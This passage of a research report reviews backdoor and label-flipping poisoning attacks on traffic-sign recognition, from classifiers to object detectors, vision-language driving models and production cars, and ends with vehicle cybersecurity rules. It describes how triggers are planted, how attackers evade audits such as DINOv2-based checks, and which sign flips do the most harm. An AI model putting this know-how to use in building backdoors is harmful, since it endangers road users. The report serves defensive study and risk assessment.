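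Their audit automates the human check. It passes each training image through DINOv2, a public network trained without labels, and averages the resulting signals $f(x)$ within each labelled class to get a typical member $\mu_c$. An image with label $\ell$ is suspicious if another class fits it better:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_c\, f(x)\cdot\mu_c \;-\; f(x)\cdot\mu_\ell.$$

Flipped images distort the averages, so the audit drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average and computes the averages again. The engineer then deletes the suspicious images and trains a new model. With 1,500 flips, the success rates before and after were:

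| Source and target | Without the audit | With the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 94.7% | 24.3% |

A model trained on clean labels classifies 6% of triggered dogs as cats, so the attack does not account for all of the last figure. On truck to deer, the audit deleted 6% of the training images. SPECTRE, the detector that Jha and colleagues recommend, cut the success rate on that pair to 1.0% but deleted 20% of every class. On dog to cat, the success rate was still 51.3% after SPECTRE was applied.

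Most earlier detectors look for poison in the features of a network trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam measured how much this hurts detection by comparing each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours, using features from several networks. They scored this check by how often it ranked a mislabelled image as more suspicious than a clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. On dog to cat, it scored 0.546 with a network trained on the poisoned labels, 0.967 with DINOv2 and 0.995 with the same kind of network trained on clean labels. Training on the poisoned labels had led the network to represent the mislabelled dogs as cats.

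An attacker who knows about the audit can choose label flips that it won't flag. In the dog-to-cat attack, the audit then caught only 1.4% of the flips. Evading the audit also restricts the attacker. In a related test against such an attacker, the backdoor worked on only about 24% of triggered dogs after an audit deleted 5% of the data. In the truck-to-deer attack, no truck looked enough like a deer to escape the simpler neighbour check.

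By analogy, stop signs relabelled as speed limits should be easy to catch, while one speed limit relabelled as another should be much harder to catch. This is a guess, since Dey and Islam tested only CIFAR-10, one network architecture and one working trigger. DINOv2 also learned from web images much like those in CIFAR-10, so it may be worse at telling apart small, blurry signs that differ in one digit.

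### Do the limits hurt source-to-target attacks more?

Compared with source-agnostic attacks, the direct evidence points the other way. Saha and colleagues trained classifiers for 20 ImageNet classes with 400 poisoned images. When the attacker wanted to flip one source class, the success rate averaged 69.3% over ten pairs. When the attacker wanted to flip every class, it was 30.7%. Jha and colleagues found a similar gap with flipped labels:

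| Flipped labels | 150 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks only | 12.4% | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Any class except deer | 17.2% | 28.0% | 58.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% |

Part of this second gap may arise because trucks are an easy source class, while the bottom row averages nine classes. This is less of a concern for the first comparison. Saha and colleagues explain the first gap by variety, since a few hundred poisoned pictures can imitate one class with a trigger much better than they can imitate nineteen. With ordinary relabelling, the attacker doesn't need to imitate anything, and the trigger's effect spreads to other classes by itself.

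Both experiments compare only how well the trigger flips images from its intended source classes. They don't test whether it also flips other classes, so they can't show that a properly confined attack is easier. Dao and colleagues come closest, with 2.5% to 3.9% collateral damage and no loss of success, but they don't compare their attack with a source-agnostic one. An attacker who can change only labels can't add cover images, and how much FLIP's trigger affects other classes is unknown.

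Source-agnostic attacks can also succeed by altering very few training images when the attacker is free to design the trigger. *Narcissus* (2022) alters only 0.05% of the training set, leaving the labels correct, to make a trigger work on images of any class. Sleeper Agent altered 1% on CIFAR-10, but it lets the attacker choose any patch as the trigger, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

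There is less evidence on untargeted attacks. Saha and colleagues call targeted attacks more challenging but didn't test untargeted ones, and their two-class experiments couldn't have distinguished the two. The Sleeper Agent results allow a rough estimate of the difference. With 500 altered images, the networks misclassified 87.0% of triggered source images and assigned 85.3% to the attacker's chosen class, so counting any wrong answer as a success would have raised the success rate by less than two percentage points. With 50 altered images, the figures were 39.0% and 24.7%, though about half of that gap could be mistakes that the network also makes on images without the trigger.

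Those networks learned from poison designed for one target, and an attacker who aimed for any wrong answer from the start might succeed more often. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) built such backdoors, some with wrong labels and some with correct ones, to prove who owns a dataset. It describes them as a smaller threat than targeted backdoors. I found no direct comparison of their success rates with those of a source-to-target attack under the same limits.

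## 2021 to 2026: from cropped pictures to signs seen from a moving car

Most experiments so far used cropped pictures in which the object fills the frame and a program has pasted in the trigger. A car's camera records a whole street, so the software has to find the sign before it can classify it, and the trigger is a paper sticker that may be far away, tilted or in shade.

### How small a sticker looks at braking distance

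Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and brakes fairly gently at 3 m/s². Leaving out reaction time, it stops within

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 32 \text{ m}.$$

An object of width $W$ at distance $d$ spans about $fW/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With $f = 2{,}000$ and a Post-it note 7.6 cm wide, that gives

$$\frac{2000 \times 0.076}{32} \approx 5 \text{ pixels}.$$

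A stop sign 75 cm wide spans about 47 pixels at the same distance. At 60 metres, the sign still spans 25 pixels, but the sticker spans only two or three.

A backdoor that only works from 15 metres may activate too late if the software has already read the stop sign correctly at 60 metres and the car has begun to slow down. The attacker needs either a backdoor that works on a sticker about five pixels wide or a bigger sticker. Higher speeds make this harder, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 100 km/h, the sticker would span about one pixel when the car has to start braking.

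### Real objects on faces

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested real objects as triggers for face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. For each object, they labelled triggered photographs of all ten people as one target person, which made the backdoor source-agnostic. These photographs made up a quarter of the training set.

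On one common network, six of the objects had success rates of 98% to 100%, while the earrings reached 69%. The rates probably include photographs of the target person, since a network without a backdoor scored 10%.

The earrings failed because of their position. The network relied mostly on the middle of the face, and other objects also became less effective when the researchers moved them off it. The success rate fell from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana.

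Wenger and colleagues also found that an attacker doesn't need photographs of the real object for training. When they digitally pasted sunglasses or a bandana into the training pictures, the real objects activated the backdoor about as well as pasted ones. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photographs did little to stop these two triggers, but with some of the smaller objects, the attack weakened along with the network's ordinary accuracy. Sunglasses and bandanas cover much of a face, so that resistance may not apply to a sticker five pixels wide.

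The defences did badly even though the backdoors were source-agnostic. Neural Cleanse detected between 0% and 60% of the backdoored networks, depending on the trigger object, and STRIP caught between 11% and 41% of triggered photographs. Wenger and colleagues say STRIP failed because it blends each photograph with another, which leaves a real object less visible than a bright digital pattern would be.

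### Laser spots on real signs

In *LaserGuider*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the test to real traffic signs, using a spot of laser light as the trigger. They poisoned 5% of a training set of Chinese signs in 66 classes with computer-drawn spots. One person then shone a laser at a sign from more than 30 metres away while another photographed it from 5 to 30 metres, producing 676 photographs with laser spots.

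The first attempt succeeded on fewer than 40% of the photographs. Xu and colleagues then adjusted the size, position, transparency and brightness of the drawn spots, which raised the success rates for three lasers to between 90.5% and 95.3%. Varying the position during training made the largest difference, because a real spot lands in a slightly different place each time.

These final rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Xu and colleagues chose the settings by measuring success on the same photographs they used for the final result. They also cropped every photograph so that the sign filled most of it. The network therefore had to handle real light and viewing angles, but it didn't have to find the sign.

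Xu and colleagues call their basic attack "one-to-one", meaning one trigger and one target. The laser was supposed to turn any sign into the target, so the attack is source-agnostic in this report's terms.

### Finding the sign before naming it

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. It usually proposes many overlapping boxes, drops those with low scores and then removes duplicates. A trigger can interfere with any of these steps, so an attacker has more options than with a classifier. *ODPure*, a 2026 defence paper, distinguishes three effects: misclassification, where the box stays in place but its label changes; disappearance, where the detector misses a real object; and generation, where it reports an object that isn't there.

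Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, showed that stop signs designed as adversarial examples didn't fool two standard detectors. They argued that a pattern would have to keep working as the scale, viewing angle and lighting changed, and as the detector's box shifted around the sign. A backdoor attacker faces the same variation but can prepare for it by varying the size and position of the trigger in the training pictures.

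### One object, every object or none

The 2017 sign network was already a detector, but Gu and colleagues only tried to change its labels. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compared four attacks on two detectors, using two large collections of everyday photographs, VOC and COCO. The chosen class was always "person". The table gives success rates.

| Effect of the trigger | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
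|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person appears where there is none | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| The object with the trigger becomes a person | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Every object in the picture becomes a person | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| A person with the trigger disappears | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

Making the detector report a nonexistent object was easiest, since the detector only had to respond to the trigger. Changing an object's label was not consistently easier or harder than hiding a person. The attacks used different trigger sizes and poisoning rates, so small differences between rows mean little.

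Of the four attacks, changing one object's label is the closest to the stop-sign attack, but Chan and colleagues put the trigger on objects of every class except "person", so it was source-agnostic. The disappearance attack had a single source class, "person", but they put its trigger only on people, so the test doesn't show whether the trigger would also hide a car.

Chan and colleagues report that a trigger of 5 by 5 pixels changed an object's label reasonably often. That is about the size of the Post-it in the braking example, but a pasted pattern has sharp edges and exact colours, while a real sticker at 32 metres looks like a small blur to the camera.

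Chan and colleagues trained detectors on poisoned COCO pictures, then retrained them on clean VOC pictures. Retraining weakened the label-changing attack most, cutting its success rate to about 18%, while the disappearance attack still worked on 63% of people with one detector and 51% with the other. The label-changing attack's remaining success depended on the source class, with 38% of cars still labeled as people but only 5% of televisions, a class that covers different objects in the two datasets.

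Chan and colleagues adapted the STRIP defence to object detectors. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed at least 30% of triggered pictures. Their own method, Detector Cleanse, missed 6.2% of pictures with the label-changing trigger at a similar false-alarm rate. It blends pieces of other objects into each box and checks whether the class probabilities vary as much as they normally would. It relies on the trigger working whatever object is underneath, so it might miss a trigger that works only on stop signs, as STRIP did.

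According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), a broader problem with using classifier defences on detectors is that most of these defences assume one label per picture.

### Signs filmed from a car

In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on video from moving cars and drones. For the sign tests, they mounted a phone on a dashboard and drove past roadside signs at 30 to 80 km/h, filming them from 10 to 60 metres away. Some signs carried a Post-it note or a flower sticker. Including the drone footage, the collection has 44 videos and more than 32,000 frames.

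Doan and colleagues found that the usual digital poisoning method, which works on classifiers, didn't produce effective attacks on detectors in these conditions. Their method, Morphing, adds extra objects with triggers to empty parts of the training pictures, and they describe it as remarkably successful. In their demonstrations, the trigger makes a detector report stop, give-way, keep-left and 80 km/h signs, among others, as a 110 km/h limit. In other demonstrations, the detector fails to report the same kinds of sign at all.

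*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks on four detectors, using pictures of real signs from the same research. The trigger was a blue square, and the attacker wanted the detectors to label any sign with the trigger as one target class. The researchers grouped the signs into broad categories, so their results don't show that a detector would mistake a stop sign for one particular speed limit.

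They also found a flaw in the usual success rate. A detector can draw two boxes around one sign, one with the attacker's label and one with the correct label, and earlier studies counted this as a success. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also measured how often the detector still reported the true class. The table gives results on real signs for an attacker who only poisons the data, using the BadDet method, and for one who also controls training.

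| Detector | Data only: target reported | Data only: true class still reported | Controls training: target reported | Controls training: true class still reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 79.8% | 81.2% | 85.2% | 44.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1% | 99.0% | 89.8% | 26.8% |
| DINO | 79.8% | 22.2% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1% | 21.8% | 67.7% | 30.9% |

(DINO here is a detector, unrelated to the DINOv2 network used for auditing labels.)

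The usual success rate can be misleading, as the results for Faster R-CNN show. When the attack used only poisoned data, the detector reported the target class for 94.1% of triggered signs, but it also reported the true class for 99.0%, so at most 1% of the signs lost their correct label. A car's response to the two conflicting labels would depend on the software that receives them.

The attacker who controls training can add a penalty to the loss function for each box that still has the true label:

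$$-\log\big(1 - \sigma(z - \tau)\big),$$

where $z$ is the score for the true class, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is close to zero when the score is well below the threshold, and it grows without limit as the score rises above it. This removed many of the double answers on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but on YOLOv5 the attacker did better with poisoned data alone.

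The high success rates for plain poisoning seem to contradict Doan and colleagues, who found it ineffective on real signs. Dunnett and colleagues measured lower success rates for Morphing, between 42% and 77%. Doan and colleagues may have counted double answers differently, which could explain part of the conflict. The broad sign categories could also matter, because they give the detector fewer classes to confuse.

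### Is a chosen wrong label harder than no label?

The same experiments can be used to compare how often an attack causes a chosen error with how often it causes any error. Dunnett and colleagues also tested an attack meant to make signs disappear, and counted it as a success whenever the detector no longer reported the true class. A sign given some other wrong label would also count, so the attack's success rate is effectively that of an untargeted attack. The comparable figure for the label-changing attack is the share of signs no longer reported as their true class.

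| Detector | Data only: label change | Data only: disappearance | Controls training: label change | Controls training: disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 18.8% | 14.5% | 55.6% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.0% | 0.5% | 73.2% | 62.0% |
| DINO | 77.8% | 70.3% | 81.5% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 78.2% | 35.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |

When the attacker controlled training, label-changing attacks averaged 70% and disappearance attacks 68%, so aiming for a particular wrong label didn't make it harder to remove the correct one. When the attacker could only poison the data, the label-changing attack did better on all four detectors, although the two methods poison the data differently.

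An attacker who needs the target label to appear and the true label to disappear will succeed less often. On Faster R-CNN, for example, the figures for the attacker who controls training imply that both happened for between 63% and 73% of signs. An attacker who only wants a car to miss a stop sign doesn't need the speed-limit label.

The disappearance column for poisoned data uses a corrected version of the attack in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022). "Untargeted" means that an object of any class disappears when it carries the trigger. On the real signs, the original version did about as well as the corrected one on three of the detectors, but on DINO it hid only 27% of signs, compared with 70% for the corrected version. Dunnett and colleagues found that the original version often produced stray boxes near the object, which lowered the detector's overall score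 and made the attack look more effective than it was.

### Distance and angle

Dunnett and colleagues' main results combine pictures from all distances, so they don't show how well the trigger works at 32 metres. In their digitally altered pictures, they set the trigger's width to a tenth of the sign's shorter side. They discarded triggers smaller than 4 pixels, so their digital tests leave out the sizes at which the attack is most likely to fail. For the camera in the braking example, a Post-it is smaller than 4 pixels beyond about 38 metres.

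Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did measure the effect of distance in *FIGhost*. Their trigger is a small heart in fluorescent ink, invisible until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. They took 104 photographs of signs 60 cm wide, from 5 metres away and under fairly dim light. The trigger made detectors report any sign as a stop sign in 96% to 100% of the photographs. Moving the heart to the middle of the sign raised the success rate by less than one percentage point on average, so position mattered much less than it did on faces.

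Beyond 20 metres, the success rate dropped sharply. Yuan and colleagues argue that this doesn't reduce the danger, because a car makes its decision only once it is close enough to recognize the sign. But a car braking at 3 m/s² can stop within 20 metres only if it is travelling at about 39 km/h or less. A faster car has to recognize a stop sign from farther away, and if it does so before the trigger starts to work, it may already be braking. Yuan and colleagues think the attack fails at long range because the sign is too small for the model to recognize. If so, the car couldn't identify the sign correctly at that range either. Reporting ordinary accuracy and attack success at each distance would show which fails first.

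*Detector Collapse* (2024) describes an attack that disrupts detection of every object in a scene. Even at 1 to 5 metres, a fixed, flat pattern became much less effective as the distance and viewing angle changed. The attack worked better when the trigger was a real basketball and the detector had learned a basketball's general appearance. A ball looks much the same from every side, so it doesn't appear narrower as the camera moves to one side, as a sticker does.

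*Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) provides about 11,800 images in which T-shirts and hats are triggers that make the detector miss a nearby person. In *Phantom* (2026), the trigger is an interaction between objects that disrupts the step for removing duplicate boxes.

### Driving models that answer in words

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which produces text answers to questions about camera pictures. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned two general-purpose models of this type, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, on poisoned examples, then tested them with questions about what the sign was and what the car should do. When a 100 km/h sign had the glowing heart on it, the model classified the sign as a stop sign and output advice to stop. The attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, about as often as it did against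 the detectors. The model's advice didn't control a vehicle.

Other attacks don't involve signs. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), a red balloon in the scene made a driving model recommend sudden acceleration in 92% of cases, with a false attack rate of 0.3%. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti in the picture with a language change in the text. It reports an average success rate of 90% and no false positives, with 2.5% of the training data poisoned. Both false-alarm figures probably come from inputs without the full trigger, so they don't measure collateral damage.

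A moving car's camera captures a trigger over several frames, which can affect how reliably an attack works. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, which predicts the next few frames of video so that another part of the system can plan the car's movements. The trigger is a particular rider, whom the backdoored model leaves out of its predictions. The attack worked more reliably when the rider was visible in all four input frames than when the rider was missing from some. In one example, the normal system steered left to avoid the rider, while the backdoored one planned to go straight ahead. Because the trigger is also the object that disappears, the attack is tied to its source more closely than one triggered by a sticker.

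### What happens to the other signs

In four separate studies, Xu, Doan, Yuan, Dunnett and their colleagues tested physical triggers on real signs, using triggers designed to work on any sign. None of them measured collateral damage, because a yield sign misread as the target class counts as a success for a source-agnostic attack. Dao and colleagues measured it with real objects, but for faces.

Research on street scenes has come closer to source-to-target attacks but has not tested them on signs. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) studies segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, and includes an attack that relabels one class of object as another. It describes a hypothetical road attack in which someone puts a printed trigger on the back of a parked car.

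If a trigger is meant to work only on stop signs, distance would probably make the sticker hard to detect before it made the sign hard to recognize. At 32 metres in the braking example, the sign is 47 pixels wide and the sticker only five. Cover images might make the problem worse, because a network that can barely detect the sticker may learn to ignore it on every sign, including stop signs. Testing this would require putting the same sticker on stop signs and several other signs, filming them all from a moving car, and reporting success and collateral damage separately at each distance.

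## What a misread sign could do, and what stands in the way

Nearly all the experiments so far tested only the label a model assigns. A backdoor can make a detector report a stop sign as a speed limit, but that label has to pass through several more stages before it changes how a car moves. Commercial systems are closed to outsiders, so the stages below are typical, and a particular car may lack some of them.

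### From the label to the car's movement

A camera behind the windscreen scans the road for signs, and the car shows them to the driver on the instrument panel or another display, as Menon (2026) explains in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs*. If the car only displays the signs, a wrong label can mislead the driver but can't directly change how the car drives. Some cars also pass the detected speed limit to adaptive cruise control, which helps keep the car within that limit, according to Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them*.

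The attack first has to replace the correct label with the wrong one. In tests by Dunnett and colleagues, data poisoning alone often left a detector reporting both classes for the same sign.

The software then combines the labels from many video frames, which favours a backdoor with a fixed target. Suppose it takes a majority vote over 50 frames, and the trigger changes the label of a stop sign in 30 of them. If all 30 wrong labels are "80 km/h", the wrong answer wins by 30 votes to 20. If they scatter at random over the 42 other classes in GTSRB, no wrong class is likely to get more than three or four votes, and "stop" wins with 20. But Wu and Zhang found that an untargeted backdoor doesn't always scatter its answers.

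Map data can help catch a misread sign. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for speed-assistance systems, lets manufacturers obtain the limit by observing signs, from electronic maps, or from both. A car that uses only its camera can't check a flipped label against a map. But a car with both can't always default to the map, because roadworks and new limits appear on signs before they appear on maps.

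In July 2026, the road-safety group Johanna.be drove about 400 km in Belgium with Tesla's supervised self-driving system. *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters account of the test, reports that the system often displayed a limit of 50 km/h even though the screen showed it had recognized 30 km/h signs. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. No attack was involved, and Reuters gives no cause for the errors, but map data may have overridden a correct camera reading. If so, map data might also override a backdoored reading, though the system would then make more mistakes wherever the map is wrong.

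Radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which scans the scene with laser pulses, measure distance or movement. They generally can't detect what is printed on a sign, so they won't correct a stop sign misread as "80 km/h". They can still detect another car crossing the junction, but adding a second sensor doesn't guarantee that obstacles will be detected. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an attack that deceives obstacle-detection systems combining cameras with lidar by keeping the two sets of data consistent.

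The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, may slow down for a junction, a bend or traffic ahead regardless of how the car reads the signs. Tesla says cars using its system match the speed of surrounding traffic. That would limit the effect of a sign misread as 80 km/h on a busy street, but not on an empty one.

Finally, a driver can look at the real sign, a check that a driverless car lacks. The Flemish transport ministry, which approved Tesla's system in Belgium, holds the driver fully responsible for correcting the system's errors. A driver can override a speed limiter just by pressing hard on the accelerator, according to the RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*. This helps when the car has picked up a false low limit. When the false limit is too high, the driver has to notice that the car is going too fast, even though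 the display shows that it isn't.

### Which flips do the most harm

| Flip | Likely result if nothing corrects it | Best chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign to speed limit | The car enters a junction without stopping | Map data, detection of crossing traffic, the driver |
| Low limit to high limit | The car drives too fast for the street | Map data, slower traffic ahead, the driver |
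| High limit to low limit | The car brakes hard in fast traffic | Map data, the driver's accelerator |
| Any sign to a random wrong sign | Depends on the sign; often the same as missing it | Voting over frames, map data |

An attacker who can choose the wrong answer can choose the worst one. Let $h(s,t)$ be the expected harm when a car reads sign $s$ as $t$. With $K$ classes,

$$\max_{t \ne s} h(s,t) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{t \ne s} h(s,t).$$

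The most harmful flip an attacker could choose does at least as much harm as a random error does on average. The two are equal only if every wrong answer is equally harmful.

For a 30 km/h sign, a backdoor that targets a higher speed limit is much more dangerous than a random error. Six of GTSRB's 42 other classes are higher limits, so a random error would produce a higher limit only one time in seven. Most other errors would probably leave the car at its previous limit, as if it had missed the sign. The backdoor can produce a high limit every time, and a car needs about seven times as far to brake at 80 km/h as at 30. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 without a backdoor, by using a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto the sign.

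For a stop sign, a random error is nearly as bad as one the attacker chooses. "Yield" would make the car slow down and "no entry" might make it stop, but the other 40 wrong classes all remove the instruction to stop. If the attacker chooses a high speed limit, the car might also accelerate into the junction.

This comparison assumes that both attacks succeed equally often. An untargeted backdoor with a slightly higher success rate could do more harm than a source-to-target one at stop signs, where it matters little which wrong label the classifier gives. It would need a much higher success rate to do more harm at 30 km/h signs.

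The harm from a false low limit depends heavily on the road. Slowing to 5 km/h inconveniences a driver in a car park but may cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. An attacker using a sticker can choose both the false label and the location, and the location matters as much as the label.

Distance estimation carries a comparable risk. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle misjudge how far away an obstacle is, and that an attacker can alter the pattern to change the apparent distance. As with speed limits, the direction of the error matters, because a car may brake too late for an obstacle that seems farther away than it is and brake needlessly for one that seems closer. The stripes interfere with the distance calculation and don't need a backdoor.

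### Hiding signs from production cars

The most informative tests of commercial sign recognition used adversarial patterns on cars whose recognition software had, as far as anyone knows, no backdoor. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 and 2024 car models from popular US brands. One recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limits and one recognized both. Only the car that recognized both could have mistaken a stop sign for a speed limit. The nearest equivalent on the car that recognized only stop signs is missing the sign.

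Wang and colleagues reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign with printed patterns. They designed each pattern on two public models, then tried it on the cars, whose models they did not know. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, three times each. Two combinations worked every time, both with stop signs and in the car that recognized both kinds of sign, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original studies transferred their patterns to unfamiliar models.

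The cars drove at only 5 mph for safety. At that speed, the last 50 metres take about 22 seconds, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. The extra time to detect each sign may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by five brands, while they tested one model from each of four brands.

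### Cars that store the signs they have seen

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that cars can store a sign for much longer than ordinary tracking does. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there, but the fourth, which recognized only stop signs, did not. Those three cleared a stored stop sign only when they passed its position, and displayed a stored speed limit at that point.

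Storage makes a sign harder to hide and a false sign easier to plant. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let $f_i$ be the attack's success rate in stretch $i$. If the stretches are independent,

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-f_i).$$

If an attack succeeds 50% of the time in each of five stretches, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but makes a false one appear 97% of the time.

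Wang and colleagues applied this model to attacks by someone who knows the detector's parameters. One method hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 6.6%. It worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but failed in 90% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the car detected the sign often enough to store it.

A stop-to-speed-limit flip has to do both things: make the speed limit appear and keep the stop sign hidden. Suppose a backdoored detector reports the speed limit with probability 0.8 in each of five stretches, and otherwise reports the stop sign. The car almost certainly stores the speed limit, but the chance that it never stores the stop sign is

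$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%.$$

The independence assumption makes this figure pessimistic for the attacker. If the trigger worked throughout 80% of approaches and failed throughout the rest, the figure would be 80%. Real results probably lie between the two figures.

A car that has stored both a stop sign and a speed limit will still stop if it obeys both, because the two don't contradict each other. If it has stored two different speed limits, they conflict and the car has to choose one.

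The distance at which the trigger works therefore matters more for stop signs than for speed limits. As in the braking example, a small sticker may span only a few pixels when the car has to start slowing down, and by then the car may already have stored the stop sign. But the three cars that recognized speed limits displayed a new limit only after passing the sign. If such a car uses its latest reading, a sticker that works only in the last 15 metres could turn a 30 into an 80. The sticker would fail if the car keeps its first reading, and Wang and colleagues didn't test which reading the cars use.

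### False signs on production cars

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the easier task of making a false sign appear. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to design patterns that look like graffiti or advertising but that a recognizer classifies as a sign the attacker has chosen. The 121 people they surveyed mistook the patterns for real signs in 21% of responses.

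They drove two production cars past the patterns, ten times in each setting. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. Few roads have a 5 km/h limit, so either these cars didn't check the reading against a map or the check didn't keep it off the display. An observer in the back seat recorded what the cars displayed, but the study doesn't report whether the cars slowed down.

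Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator. A false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while patterns from two earlier methods never did. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to range. A recognizer detected the new pattern from as far as 30 metres, but one of the older patterns worked only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision.

### What carries over to a backdoor

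A backdoor changes the recognition model, and the car stores and displays signs only after that model has classified them. A car that stores signs would therefore also store those misread by a backdoored model, and one that displays an implausible 5 km/h limit when shown a patterned poster would probably also display such a limit if a backdoor produced it.

These success rates don't predict how well a backdoor would work. Wang and colleagues' patterns mostly failed on models that the attacker had never seen, but a backdoor attacker has already influenced the model in the car, so a backdoor could succeed more often than 6.7% of the time. The 97% for DiffSign isn't a reliable guide either, because a false sign on a poster has no real sign underneath to compete with it.

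Neither study made a production car read a real stop sign as a speed limit sign. They also give no evidence that an outsider could tamper with a manufacturer's model or training data, as a backdoor would require.

### The record of real incidents

A general news search found no confirmed backdoor in a deployed sign recognizer, but it did not cover incident databases or use the term "backdoor", so it is weak evidence that none exists. Gupta and Passerone treat data poisoning as one of eight ways to attack a car's vision system. They cite a fatal Tesla crash in Florida and a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car hit a pedestrian, as signs of unreliable vision, not as attacks.

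A backdoor could also go unnoticed because ordinary errors are common. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* describes tests of three cars by the UK organization Thatcham Research. The worst car displayed the correct limit over 91.3% of the distance driven, just above the EU's threshold for approval, but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. The best car was correct over 98% of the distance and at 90% of the changes, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*.

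The worst car missed about one in four speed limit changes without any attack, so an investigator who learned that it had missed one would have little reason to suspect sabotage. Repeated errors at the same sign would be more suspicious, especially if they stopped when someone removed a sticker. Finding that pattern requires records from several cars, or at least from several trips past the sign.

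### What the rules require

Vehicle cybersecurity rules cover suppliers but don't mention training data. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from UNECE, the United Nations body that harmonizes vehicle rules, requires a manufacturer to identify and manage supplier-related risks before a vehicle type can be approved. Its list of threats includes hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack", which fits a backdoored sign recognizer well. The remedy it lists for this threat is to follow cybersecurity best practices in development. The regulation doesn't mention machine learning or require manufacturers to inspect training images or search models for triggers.

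A manufacturer's risk assessment must cover every relevant risk, including poisoning, even though poisoning isn't listed by name. But approval authorities test only a sample of the documented security measures, and they focus on risks the assessment rated high. If a manufacturer rates a poisoned sign recognizer as unlikely, the authority may never test for it.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles for attacks after sale, keep data for forensic analysis and report at least once a year. These duties are better suited to attacks that break into a car's software or communications than to a sticker that activates a backdoor. The sticker gives nobody unauthorized access to the car, and the recognizer runs exactly the software that the manufacturer installed. Unless the stored data include camera images, they may show only an ordinary speed-limit reading.

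Suppliers don't apply for approval. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains that the manufacturer must work out which suppliers could introduce a risk and pass security requirements on to them, for example through contracts. A contract could also require the supplier to hand over the training data for inspection.

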